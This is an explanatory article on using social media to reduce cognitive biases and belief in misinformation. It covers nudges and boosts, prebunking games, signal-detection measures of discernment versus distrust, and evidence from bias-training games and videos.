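# Using Social Media to Correct Biased Judgment: Methods, Evidence and Objections

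## What debiasing is and why social media has been proposed for it

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated standard, such as logic, probability or the known facts. Debiasing is any intervention meant to reduce such a bias, by changing either the person or the setting in which they judge. Psychologists have been developing these interventions for about fifty years. More recently, some researchers, governments and technology companies have wanted to reach whole populations with them, and social media is the obvious channel.

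Bias differs from ordinary error in being systematic. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy every morning is biased, while one whose readings vary randomly is only unreliable. Calling a judgment biased also requires a standard to compare it with. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015), in *A User's Guide to Debiasing*, distinguish failures of coherence from failures of correspondence. Coherence fails when a person's judgments contradict one another. For example, someone may prefer $20 today to $25 in a week, yet prefer $25 in 51 weeks to $20 in 50 weeks, although the wait for the extra $5 is a week either way. Correspondence fails when people consistently misjudge the world. The choice of standard also limits who counts as biased. By this account, a person who plans to eat well but keeps giving in to snacks is a candidate for debiasing, while a person who plans to eat badly and does so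 is not, even if a doctor would want to intervene.

Three biases come up repeatedly in this field. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's views and to dismiss or reinterpret the rest. Someone who has decided that a new colleague is lazy will notice each late arrival and forget the evenings when the colleague worked late.

Overconfidence means being more certain than one's accuracy justifies. For example, a quiz player who is 90 per cent certain of every answer but gets 60 per cent right is overconfident. People who are skilled in one area can still be overconfident in another. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) give the example of weather forecasters, whose stated chances of rain match how often it rains, but who are overconfident when they answer general-knowledge questions.

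The bias blind spot is people's belief that others are biased but they themselves are not. A football fan can see that rival supporters' loyalty to their team affects how they judge the referee, and still think his own complaints are fair. This bias is a problem for any public debiasing programme because people who see nothing wrong with their own judgment have little reason to accept help with it.

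### Training, incentives and settings

Morewedge and colleagues describe three routes to better judgment: change the incentives, change the setting in which people choose, or train the person.

Incentives can work well. In one study, halving the price of fresh fruit in school cafeterias raised sales fourfold. But incentives can also backfire. When Israeli daycare centres began to fine parents for late pickups, late pickups increased, because the fine made lateness a service parents could buy rather than an act of rudeness. A reward for accuracy also helps only people who know how to be more accurate. Those who misjudge how biased they are may correct in the wrong way, and higher stakes can then make the error worse.

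Changing the setting in which people decide, which specialists call "choice architecture", requires much less of them. For example, replacing a car that does 16 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves one and a quarter gallons over 100 miles, while going from 34 to 50 saves a little under one. It is easy to assume the opposite, but buyers see the difference more readily when the label gives gallons per 100 miles. The label doesn't make them better at arithmetic, though, and critics of the approach complain that it tends to reduce bias in only one context.

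Training could achieve more, because a trained person could in principle apply the skill to different problems, but it can also fail in more ways. According to Soll and colleagues, a person correcting a faulty intuition has to stop and reflect, know at least roughly which rule should replace the intuition, and apply that rule reasonably well. Most early attempts at training had disappointing results. For instance, philosophers with training in logic showed the same inconsistencies across similar moral dilemmas as academics without it. Morewedge and colleagues were more hopeful about their own half-hour videos and hour-long games, which reduced several biases for at least two months.

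### Nudges, boosts and nudge plus

Most proposals to use social media for debiasing come from behavioural public policy, whose tools include nudges, boosts and "nudge plus". A nudge changes how choices are presented to steer behaviour without removing options. The standard example is Save More Tomorrow, a pension plan in which employees commit part of their future pay rises to savings, so their take-home pay never falls. A boost builds a skill people can then use on their own, such as a simple rule for keeping household and business money apart. "Nudge plus" combines a nudge with a prompt to think about it.

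The tools rest on different assumptions about the person. A nudge works with people's automatic habits, so it can succeed even when they are paying no attention, provided the designer steers them in the right direction. According to Banerjee, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues (2024), in *It's time we put agency into Behavioural Public Policy*, a boost works only if the person accepts the training, acquires the skill, and then uses it when a problem arises. That is a lot to ask of someone scrolling through social media. Nudge plus assumes that people have a little attention to spare and are willing to consult their own goals. In one version, researchers first asked people whether they wanted to eat more sustainably, then preselected sustainable dishes only for those who said yes.

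Of the tools they compare, Banerjee and colleagues rate boosts highest for mental effort and lowest for risk of manipulation, and nudge plus lowest for effort and highest for risk. These ratings are judgments based mainly on how the tools are designed, and the researchers offer them to start a debate. Still, it is plausible that methods that demand less of people depend more on the good intentions of whoever runs them.

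Researchers define "debiasing" differently. Banerjee and colleagues use it only for techniques that make people reflect as they decide, for example by asking them to consider the opposite view. A review by Fasolo and co-authors in the *Journal of Management* treats debiasing and choice architecture as separate approaches with distinct cognitive mechanisms. Soll and colleagues include choice architecture in debiasing. Their broader definition suits social media better, since a single campaign may teach a skill in a video and also change the screen on which people use it.

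### How the proposal reached social media

Debiasing was proposed as public policy before it was linked to social media. In *Debiasing through Law*, Jolls and Sunstein (2006) argued that legal rules could reduce people's errors directly, whereas lawmakers had usually tried to protect people from the results of those errors.

In a short piece in *The Psychologist*, Scott Lilienfeld, a clinical psychologist at Emory University, imagined a debiasing curriculum taught across several countries to protect future generations against fanaticism, and suggested starting with small pilot studies. *Giving Debiasing Away*, published in 2009 by Lilienfeld, Ammirati and Landfield, developed the idea more fully. It argues that ideological extremism contributes heavily to conflict between groups, and that confirmation bias contributes heavily to extremism. If both claims hold, debiasing the general public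 "on a grand scale" might be psychology's most valuable contribution to peace.

They were candid about how little the field had to offer. A search of a psychology database in June 2008 gave them 1,211 references for "cognitive bias" or its plural and only 158 for "debias" or "debiasing". They also listed reasons why even a well-designed programme might fail:

- The bias blind spot may leave people uninterested.
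- People may see no personal benefit in judging better.
- Critical thinking learned on one kind of problem often stays there.
- Personality, culture and stage of development may change who benefits.
- Some techniques backfire. People who struggle to think of many alternative outcomes to an event can end up more certain that the actual outcome was inevitable.
- Extremism also runs on hatred, which reasoning exercises may not touch.

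Lilienfeld and colleagues described blogs as part of the problem, because blogs made it easier for partisans to find information they agreed with and screen out the rest. Their article did not suggest using social media for debiasing.

Ten years later the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began as a unit of the British government, turned to online behaviour. In *The behavioural science of online harm and manipulation* (2019), Costa and Halpern argued that the internet magnifies familiar biases because people online decide fast and face too much information. On phones, the first three search results get more than 70 per cent of clicks. Companies can exploit such habits, and can experiment on enormous numbers of customers to find out what works best. Costa and Halpern wanted governments and firms to use the same knowledge to benefit users. Among other things, they recommended research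 into building resilience against disinformation, and prompts to make people reflect before posting something harmful. They called the paper exploratory, and much of it concerns shopping, privacy and gambling.

By 2020 the proposals extended to the design of the feed. One idea was to show how many people had seen a post as well as how many had liked it, since 4,000 likes look less like a consensus when 1.5 million people have seen the post. Another was to let users see and change the criteria that rank their feeds. Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig (2020), in *Citizens Versus the Internet*, put more weight on boosts. They reasoned that public bodies are unlikely to beat commercial designers at nudging, because the designers have the data and the money, while a skill is still useful after a platform changes its layout. The argument about skills holds only if people keep the skill and remember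 to use it.

### A large audience and a poor classroom

One reason social media has been proposed for debiasing is its reach. Facebook had 2.7 billion monthly users in the third quarter of 2020, far more than any school system could reach. A larger audience also lowers the cost per person, because a video costs the same to make whether a thousand people watch it or a million.

Timing may matter more than either. A classroom lesson comes months or years before the decision it should improve, and what people learn about statistical reasoning in the laboratory transfers less well after a few weeks. A platform can deliver a message while someone is deciding what to believe or share. Costa and Halpern describe a similar intervention at the London police. Staff received a harmless imitation of a phishing email, and anyone who typed in a password immediately saw a few simple rules for avoiding such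 emails. This "teachable moment" cut later mistakes by almost 30 per cent. Because the example concerns email security, it supports the timing but is little evidence about any particular bias.

Platforms can also run experiments faster than most schools or ministries could. A company can show a message to a random half of its users, withhold it from the rest, and compare what the two groups share.

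People often use social media when they are tired, hurried or distracted. Soll and colleagues list fatigue, distraction and time pressure among the conditions that weaken the deliberate thinking people use to catch their own mistakes. They doubt that warning people at such moments to be careful helps much, because people may not recognise that they are tired, distracted or rushed. Much of the distraction is there by design. Endless pages remove the natural point at which a reader might stop, and Kozyreva and colleagues describe online settings as built primarily to serve commercial interests and hold attention. The half-hour training video used in the laboratory therefore has to be cut to a length people will tolerate between two other posts.

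Platforms' financial incentives also work against debiasing, because a user who hesitates, checks a source and decides not to share gives the platform less activity to sell. Ranking systems based on a person's preferences tend to show more of what that person already believes, so a debiasing message may appear among material that reinforces the bias.

### Correcting a bias and correcting a false belief

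Lilienfeld and colleagues wanted to reduce confirmation bias, but most later work on social media targets misinformation. Public events explain much of this change. Scandals over Facebook's handling of personal data, revelations about political advertising aimed at individual voters, and false claims during the COVID-19 pandemic made online falsehood an urgent problem for governments. The European Union had adopted a code of practice on disinformation by 2018. Convenience probably also contributed. Researchers can use a fact-checker's verdict to classify a headline as false, but they have to build a test before they can show that someone weighs evidence unfairly.

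The two problems overlap, but a person can have either without the other. Suppose a reader believes a false report of a bus strike because a usually reliable local paper printed it. She has reasoned well from bad information. She needs the right fact, and Soll and colleagues explicitly exclude supplying new facts from debiasing. They do include presenting facts people already have in a form they can use, and they treat the boundary as a matter of degree. If she reads the paper's correction and still believes in the strike, she shows a bias that psychologists call belief perseverance, and giving her the fact again may not correct it.

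Bias is just as easy to find when the content isn't false. In *Assessing Susceptibility Factors of Confirmation Bias in News Feed Reading*, Boonprakong, Pareek and colleagues (2025) showed people opinions on controversial issues in a feed modelled on Twitter. Participants ranked headlines by how much they wanted to read them, recalled what they had read, and rated the reliability of individual posts. A fact-checker would have found little to correct in these opinions, but the researchers could still measure how far people relied on their prior beliefs at each step. This tendency was stronger in people with strong political beliefs or a habit of low-effort thinking. True news can also engage people's biases. Costa and Halpern cite research on Russian interference in the 2016 American election which found that it relied mainly on local news, including local stories shared with a highly partisan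 slant.

Reducing either belief in fake news or confirmation bias may not reduce the other. Costa and Halpern report a 2018 study which found that a lack of analytical thinking explained belief in partisan fake news better than a wish to confirm existing views did. If that is right, a campaign could make people much better at spotting invented stories without much reducing their confirmation bias.

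The methods now in use reflect the shift in target from bias to misinformation. Bias training is the clearest attempt to reduce bias itself, while most trials of the other methods measure how people handle misinformation.

- Bias training uses videos or games to teach people to recognise particular biases in their own judgment and to counter them.
- Prebunking, also called inoculation, warns people about a manipulation technique or false claim, with a weakened example and a refutation, before they meet it.
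- Accuracy prompts are short messages that draw attention to whether content is accurate, without saying which content is false.
- Friction adds a step or a delay before a user can post or share.
- Community Notes, on the platform X (formerly Twitter), lets users write and rate notes on posts, and a note appears only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.
- Feed changes alter which posts people see and in what order.
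- Peer-network methods let people see one another's judgments and revise their own.

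## Choosing the error to correct and the measure of success

People who run a debiasing programme have to define correct judgment before they can claim to have improved it. If a user stops believing a post, that is progress only if the post deserved disbelief. For misinformation, the usual standards are a fact-checker's verdict, the reliability of the source, expert consensus, or the absence of manipulation techniques such as scapegoating. For confirmation bias, the standard is that people should examine a claim equally carefully whether or not it suits them.

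An invented story on a hoax website fails all the misinformation standards at once. Many ordinary posts pass one and fail another.

### Two hard cases

Some campaigns teach people that words like "horrifying" can be a sign of manipulation. Suppose a town's emergency service posts: "The dam is failing. Leave now or you could drown." If the dam is failing, the post should be frightening. A user who scrolls past because they have learned to distrust frightening posts has applied the lesson and made a dangerous mistake. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, caution that emotional wording in real tweets does not necessarily amount to emotional manipulation. It would be better to judge whether the emotion fits the facts, but people can do that only if they know the facts, and a lesson about wording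 doesn't supply them.

The opposite difficulty is a headline that is true but misleading. In 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that health officials were investigating. There was no evidence at the time that the vaccine had caused the death, but the headline's wording suggested that it had. The article became the most shared story on Facebook in the first quarter of that year. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) use this case to argue for defining misinformation broadly, as anything "demonstrably false or otherwise misleading".

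Their definition covers the headline, but somebody has to decide what counts as misleading. It may be easier to test what readers conclude. A researcher could ask whether a doctor died after a vaccination (yes) and whether the report shows that the vaccine caused the death (no). Someone who answers both correctly has judged the story well, and nobody has to decide whether the headline is misinformation. This makes the test longer, and each story needs its own questions.

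How researchers test a correction also depends on which mistakes they think matter. Many trials have shown people only false posts and counted it a success when belief in them fell. By that measure, a person who disbelieves everything gets a perfect score. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, argue that such trials treat belief in true content as unimportant, although rejecting a true report that vaccines work often amounts to holding a false belief. They recommend showing people a mix of true and false posts, making discernment the main outcome, then analysing each type of post separately to see where any change came from. They accept that a programme may have another goal, such as reducing the total amount of false content, as long as the researchers commit to it before the trial.

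### From spotting a technique to acting differently

Researchers can look for success at several points. In rough order of distance from the lesson, they are:

1. Recognising a technique when asked, for example saying whether a post uses scapegoating.
2. Rating claims as true or false, or as more or less reliable.
3. Intending to share, which researchers usually measure by asking people what they would do.
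4. Actually sharing, on a real platform or a realistic copy of one.
5. Later decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated.

An intervention that improves one measure may not improve another. Khimani, in *Does misinformation inoculation really work?*, summarises five experiments in which researchers from Cornell and MIT showed people a video about emotional manipulation. Viewers got better at spotting emotional manipulation, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones unless they had also seen an accuracy prompt. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports a similar gap in a trial where some participants received a briefing on misinformation strategies. Briefed participants named one of the strategies in 4.1 per cent of their explanations for their ratings of false claims, compared with 1.3 per cent among people without a briefing, but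 their average discernment did not improve significantly.

Better ratings may not change what people share either, because belief is only one reason for sharing. Van der Linden and colleagues note that people sometimes share stories they know to be false because they expect social rewards or find the stories entertaining. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), which covers fact-checking trials in three countries, therefore treats belief and sharing as separate main outcomes. But it measures sharing only for false claims, so a fall could also mean that people had become less willing to share anything.

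People can easily say they would not share a post, and being asked reminds them to think. To get closer to real behaviour, Wang and colleagues had participants scroll through a simulated feed in which they could like and share posts. A short video about emotional manipulation reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when researchers had written the whole feed around that technique. The effect disappeared when the feed contained real tweets or posts using other techniques. Participants probably still paid more attention to this feed than they would to a real one. They clicked on 13.3 per cent of the real tweets, while a field study of Facebook users had found a rate of 8.3 per cent.

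Evidence about later decisions is the most limited. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that conversations with an AI system corrected false beliefs but did not give people a lasting skill. Beliefs may also be only loosely connected to behaviour. According to van der Linden and colleagues, misinformation has large effects on beliefs, modest effects on attitudes and small effects on intentions, and few studies of health misinformation have measured behaviour directly. Those findings concern the harm misinformation does, but they suggest that a campaign could correct a false belief and change very little of what people do.

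The same sequence applies to cognitive bias. Someone may be able to define confirmation bias, avoid it on a test problem, and still show it while reading a social media feed an hour later. The training that Morewedge and colleagues studied improved people's answers to test problems, which is roughly the second stage.

### Telling discernment from distrust

If people reject more false posts after a campaign, they may have become better at telling true from false, or they may have started rejecting more posts of every kind. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip on the screen was an aircraft or static, and could catch more aircraft simply by raising the alarm more often.

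The theory assumes that each post leaves a reader with some impression of how plausible it is. True posts seem more plausible on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reader accepts any post that passes a personal cutoff. Discernment is the distance between the two groups. Response bias depends on where the cutoff lies relative to them. Researchers can calculate both from the share of true posts that people accept, *H*, and the share of false posts that they accept, *F*:

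*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −0.5[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(60%) is 0.25, *z*(40%) is −0.25 and *z*(30%) is −0.52. Discernment, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), is zero when people accept true and false posts equally often. Response bias, *c*, is positive when people lean towards rejecting posts and negative when they lean towards accepting them.

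Here are two invented campaigns that start from the same place:

| | True posts accepted (*H*) | False posts accepted (*F*) | Discernment (*d′*) | Response bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| After campaign A | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| After campaign B | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |

For campaign A, *d′* is 0 − (−0.52), or 0.52, and *c* is −0.5 × (0 − 0.52), or 0.26. Both campaigns cut acceptance of false posts from 40 to 30 per cent, so they would score the same in a trial that showed people only false posts. But campaign A worked almost entirely by making people more distrustful, while campaign B made them better at telling true posts from false ones.

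Response bias (*c*) also rises under campaign B, even though people accept as many true posts as before. *c* measures how readily people reject posts overall, so it rises even when all the extra rejections are of false posts. A rise in *c* is therefore a reason to check whether people accept fewer true posts, but it is not enough to show that a campaign did harm.

The damage from added distrust depends on what is in the feed, and most users rarely see false content. Suppose a feed has 950 true posts and 50 false ones, and before either campaign people accept 570 of the true posts and 20 of the false ones. After campaign A they accept 475 and 15, so they reject 95 more true posts and five more false ones. That is an improvement only if believing a false post does more than 19 times as much harm as dismissing a true one, which might be the case if the false posts recommend drinking disinfectant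 and the true ones report football results. Campaign B leads people to reject the same five false posts without rejecting any more true ones.

Many researchers use a simpler measure of discernment, the average rating of true posts minus the average rating of false posts. With acceptance rates in place of ratings, this measure gives the right result here, since the gap is 20 percentage points before the campaigns, 20 after campaign A and 30 after campaign B. However, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, warn that subtraction can mix up discernment and response bias. Suppose people accept 90 per cent of true posts and 50 per cent of false ones before a campaign that makes them stricter without changing *d′*. Afterwards, they might accept 78 per cent of true posts and 31 per cent of false ones. The gap would grow from 40 points to 47, so the campaign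 would appear to have improved discernment when it had only made people more suspicious.

The formula for *d′* is limited by its assumption that impressions of true and false posts follow bell curves with the same spread. When people rate posts on a scale, researchers can avoid this assumption by using a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. On a seven-point scale, they first count only posts rated 7 as accepted, then posts rated 6 or higher, and so on, plotting *H* against *F* each time. The area under the curve is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who rates every true post above every false one.

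The choice of measure can change a trial's headline result. In the briefing trial described above, the main measure, the difference between average ratings, showed no significant gain. The area under the curve, a secondary measure, was 0.042 higher with the briefing than without it, which was just statistically significant (*p* = .047). If the researchers had been free to choose the measure after seeing the data, they could have reported either a success or a failure. Guay and colleagues therefore want researchers to register the measure, and any weighting of true against false posts, before the trial begins.

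#### Measuring a cognitive bias with the same tools

None of these figures measures confirmation bias. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* distinguishes three reasons why people accept false claims: they cannot tell true from false, they accept claims too readily in general, or they too readily accept claims that suit their side. The third, myside bias, is closest to what Lilienfeld and colleagues hoped to reduce.

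To measure it, researchers can calculate *c* separately for posts that suit a person's views and posts that do not. A reader might accept 70 per cent of true posts and 50 per cent of false posts that favour her party, but 50 per cent of true posts and 30 per cent of false posts that favour the other. Her discernment is 0.52 for both sets of posts, but her response bias is −0.26 for those that favour her own party and +0.26 for those that favour the other. If the test contains equal numbers of posts from each side, she accepts 60 per cent of true posts and 40 per cent of false posts overall. These are the figures in the "before" row of the table, where *c* is zero, so she appears even-handed on average.

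This kind of bias may matter more than poor discernment. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* cites research by Nahon and colleagues on COVID-19 vaccines, in which the difference in response bias between pro-vaccine and anti-vaccine statements predicted susceptibility to misinformation better than discernment did. One objection is that a double standard can be reasonable, since a doctor should want more evidence for the claim that a vaccine is useless than for the claim that it works. A gap in *c* therefore shows that people treat the two sides differently, but whether that is an error depends on how good their reasons are for their existing beliefs.

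### Do these programmes mainly spread distrust?

Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether prebunking works like campaign A or campaign B. The argument is about how people handle misinformation, since the trials were not designed to measure confirmation bias or other cognitive biases. The argument began with two browser games, Bad News and Go Viral!, in which players pretend to spread misinformation to learn its techniques. Early trials found that players rated false posts as less reliable afterwards, and several of the papers concluded that the games had made players better at spotting misinformation. Some of these trials collected or reported little data on true posts. One showed people 18 false tweets and only three true ones, and its report left out the ratings of the true tweets.

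Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, used ROC curves to reanalyse five published papers covering 17,867 people. Discernment improved by 0.17 standard deviations among players and by 0.09 in control groups, who played Tetris or nothing, which is well within the difference chance would produce. Players had mostly become more suspicious. Their shift towards rejecting posts was 0.57, compared with 0.16 in the control groups, a difference too large to put down to chance.

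The largest trial, with 13,564 players, fits this account less well. Acceptance of false posts fell, acceptance of true posts barely changed, and discernment rose slightly. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham discount the improvement because the true headlines came from well-known news events, while researchers had made up the false ones. Players were already nearly certain that the true headlines were true, so a general increase in suspicion would have reduced acceptance mainly of the false ones. This is a fair objection to using the trial as evidence for the game, but it also makes the trial poor evidence that the game damages trust in true news.

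A game might make people suspicious of everything by reminding them that the internet is full of lies, so that they raise their cutoff and demand more from any post before they accept it. Or players may start to see signs of manipulation in true news too, sometimes correctly, since respectable newspapers also use loaded words and polarised coverage. Ratings alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because both produce the same values of *H* and *F*, but the remedies would differ. A reminder that most news is true might help players who have raised their cutoff, while those who see manipulation everywhere need practice on true posts that use emotional language.

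The tests may cause part of the shift. If nearly every post in a test is false, people can learn during the test that "false" is usually the right answer. But the control groups took the same tests and shifted much less, and the Go Viral! trial used equal numbers of true and false posts, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports new data from four versions of an earlier Bad News trial, each run by a different team of undergraduates at the University of Victoria. The four versions had 353 participants in all and used more true tweets than the original. Among players, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true tweets by 0.51. ROC curves showed no improvement in players' ability to tell true tweets from false ones.

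The concern extends beyond games. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They tried two versions of each, one like those already in use and one meant to cause less distrust. In the United States, five of the six messages lowered belief in false claims. Four lowered belief in true claims in the United States, and four did so in Poland. The results in Hong Kong were in the same direction but were not statistically significant. The redesigned messages did no better than the standard ones.

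Both American fact-checks improved people's discernment rather than only making them more distrustful. The one that named the source of a false claim reduced ratings of false claims by 0.35 and of true claims by 0.11. The other messages did not clearly improve discernment, and in Poland one style of news coverage made it worse. Hoes and colleagues worry even about small losses of trust because people see far more reliable news than misinformation, which is the same arithmetic as in the feed of 1,000 posts. But when they surveyed the Americans again a week later, both the harm and the benefit had disappeared.

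Researchers who had developed and tested prebunking replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved discernment without increasing response bias, and concluded that the method could be used more widely without undermining trust in credible news.

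This is much more data than the critics had, and it includes videos, which the 2023 reanalysis did not cover. But Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as false posts that were unrealistically easy to recognise, more experiments would not remove it. Stafford also counts the work of Hoes and colleagues as independent evidence that discernment does not improve. That goes too far, given the American fact-checks and because none of the messages in that work was a prebunking game. The Victoria replications are better independent evidence against the games.

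Seabrooke and colleagues have since run another independent test of Bad News. An earlier trial in India had found an unusually large improvement in discernment, but all its participants saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the order for about half of them. Neither discernment nor response bias changed significantly. Their trial was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it counts against the earlier result of 0.45 but could have missed a small benefit. It also doesn't support the idea that the game always increases distrust.

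The dispute remains open. *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, a review of such games, describes the disagreement but does not settle it. Programmes against misinformation can improve discernment, so added distrust is not inevitable. But several independent tests of a popular game found no improvement, and two groups of researchers found a loss of trust in true content, so a new campaign may do harm even if an earlier one did not.

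Adding true material to the training may help. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues supplemented an inoculation game with exercises that told players whether their judgments were right. According to Seabrooke and colleagues' summary of one of the experiments, players shifted towards distrust by 0.16 standard deviations with the exercises and 0.35 with the game alone. The gain in discernment was tiny, at 0.06.

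*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) similarly found that brief tips about specific visual flaws helped people identify AI-generated images without making them doubt real ones. An earlier training programme had made people more likely to call any image fake, possibly because it never showed them real ones. The equivalent for a campaign about emotional language would be to include alarming but true posts, like the dam warning, in both the lesson and the test.

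### Everyone assigned and everyone reached

Even with a good measure, comparing the wrong people can mislead researchers. On social media, many users meant to receive a message never see it, so researchers can state its effect in two ways. The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference in outcomes between everyone assigned to the intervention and everyone assigned to the control group, whether or not they saw the message. The effect on the treated is the estimated effect among those the intervention reached.

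Suppose a platform randomly assigns one million users to receive a video in their feeds and another million to a control group. Only 200,000 of the first million watch it. Over the next month, 48,000 people in the video group share at least one false story, compared with 50,000 in the control group. The intention-to-treat effect is a fall from 5.0 to 4.8 per cent, or 0.2 percentage points. If the video affected only those who watched it, and nobody in the control group saw it, the whole reduction of 2,000 people came from the 200,000 viewers. The effect on the treated is therefore a fall of 2,000 in 200,000, or one percentage point.

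Comparing viewers directly with non-viewers would overstate the video's effect, because people who choose to watch a video about misinformation are already less likely to share false stories. Suppose 6,000 of the 200,000 viewers (3 per cent) shared a false story, as did 42,000 of the 800,000 non-viewers (5.25 per cent). The difference is 2.25 percentage points, but 4 per cent of the viewers would have shared one without the video, so the true effect is 1 point.

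A similar problem can arise when researchers drop participants who did not pay attention. The supplement to *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a pooled analysis of trials, notes that researchers generally remove people who fail a check on whether they took in the intervention. If the people who fail in the campaign group differ from those who fail in the control group, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. When more than a third of their participants failed the check, Hoes and colleagues took the safer course of analysing the results both with and without them, and the findings held.

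Someone deciding whether to pay for the campaign needs the intention-to-treat effect, because the budget also covers the 800,000 people who scrolled past. The effect on the treated is more useful to the people making the video, since it helps them judge whether to improve the message or get more people to see it.

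## Training people to notice their own biases

Most bias training combines some of the four strategies that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff set out in 1982: warning people about a bias, explaining which way it pushes their judgment, giving them feedback on their decisions, and coaching them through extended practice. A video can deliver the warning and explanation to any number of viewers. Feedback and coaching take longer, and the trainer has to know what each person got wrong.

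### What a lesson looks like

Lessons on confirmation bias teach people to look for evidence that could prove them wrong. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) describes an exercise in which a baker replaces her usual ingredients with honey, margarine and brown flour. The cake turns out well, and she thinks the honey made the difference. The exercise teaches people to test her belief by going back to sugar, keeping the margarine and brown flour, and seeing whether the cake is still good. Another cake with honey might turn out well because of the margarine.

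The exercise comes from a detective game, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, in which players search for a missing neighbour and make decisions on thin evidence. After each level, experts explain the biases that the decisions were meant to provoke. Players then find out how biased their own choices were and practise on new problems. In the equivalent training video, actors demonstrate the biases and a narrator suggests ways to avoid them, but viewers get no feedback on their own judgment.

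Morewedge and colleagues compared games with videos in two experiments, each covering three biases. In each experiment, about 240 people completed the laboratory session and about 195 took a follow-up test online. The follow-up came eight weeks later for the first three biases in the table below and 12 weeks later for the other three. The table gives the reduction in each bias in standard deviations. A reduction of 1 means the average person ended up less biased than about 84 per cent of people were before the training.

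| Bias | Game, straight after | Game, later | Video, straight after | Video, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Fundamental attribution error (blaming character for what the situation explains) | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Anchoring (relying too much on the first figure or fact one meets) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
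| Representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks) | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Social projection (assuming that others think and feel as one does) | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

These are large effects for an hour of training, but the video, the format that would suit social media, was least effective against some of the biases that matter most there. Its effect on confirmation bias was modest at first and smaller after eight weeks. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) reviews two experiments by other teams in which a training video did not reduce confirmation bias.

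People also learn to identify a bias more easily than they learn to avoid it. In the first experiment, people who watched the video became better than the game players at identifying biases in examples (69 out of 100, against 59), but they remained more biased than the players.

### Watching someone else decide

Everyone in those two experiments received some training, so part of the improvement could have come from taking a similar test twice. Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020), in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, added an untrained group for comparison. Their 277 participants played the second game, watched the training video, watched another participant's game live on a screen, or took a five-minute break. People who only took the break improved about a quarter as much as those who watched the video, so practice explains some of the earlier gains but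 not most of them.

Watching another player reduced bias more than the video did, and not significantly less than playing the game. The player's skill didn't matter. This is encouraging for social media, where many people already enjoy watching strangers play games and make decisions. However, the game took an average of 58 minutes.

Yoon and colleagues also tried a lesson of about five minutes that taught a single rule, to average your own guess with someone else's. Participants guessed the weight of household objects such as a teapot, saw another person's guess, and could then revise their own. Averaging the two guesses usually improves accuracy. If a teapot weighs three pounds and the guesses are two and five, the average is three and a half, which is closer than either guess. Some participants read a paragraph explaining this, some watched a recording of a person averaging guesses with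 a calculator, and some did both.

In the more realistic version of the experiment, with 896 people, watching the recording increased use of the rule by 0.54 standard deviations compared with no lesson. The written paragraph had a larger effect than the recording, and the two together worked best. So a few minutes can be enough to teach a simple rule, although the participants used it straight away, on more household objects, with another person's guess in front of them.

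### Using the skill without a reminder

Psychologists call it transfer when people apply what they have learned to a different kind of problem. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman doubted that bias training would transfer to everyday life, where nothing reminds people to look for bias. But when Morewedge and colleagues tested players of the detective game on six forms of confirmation bias, the players improved on all six, including three the game hadn't taught. The players knew, though, that they were answering questions for the researchers who had trained them.

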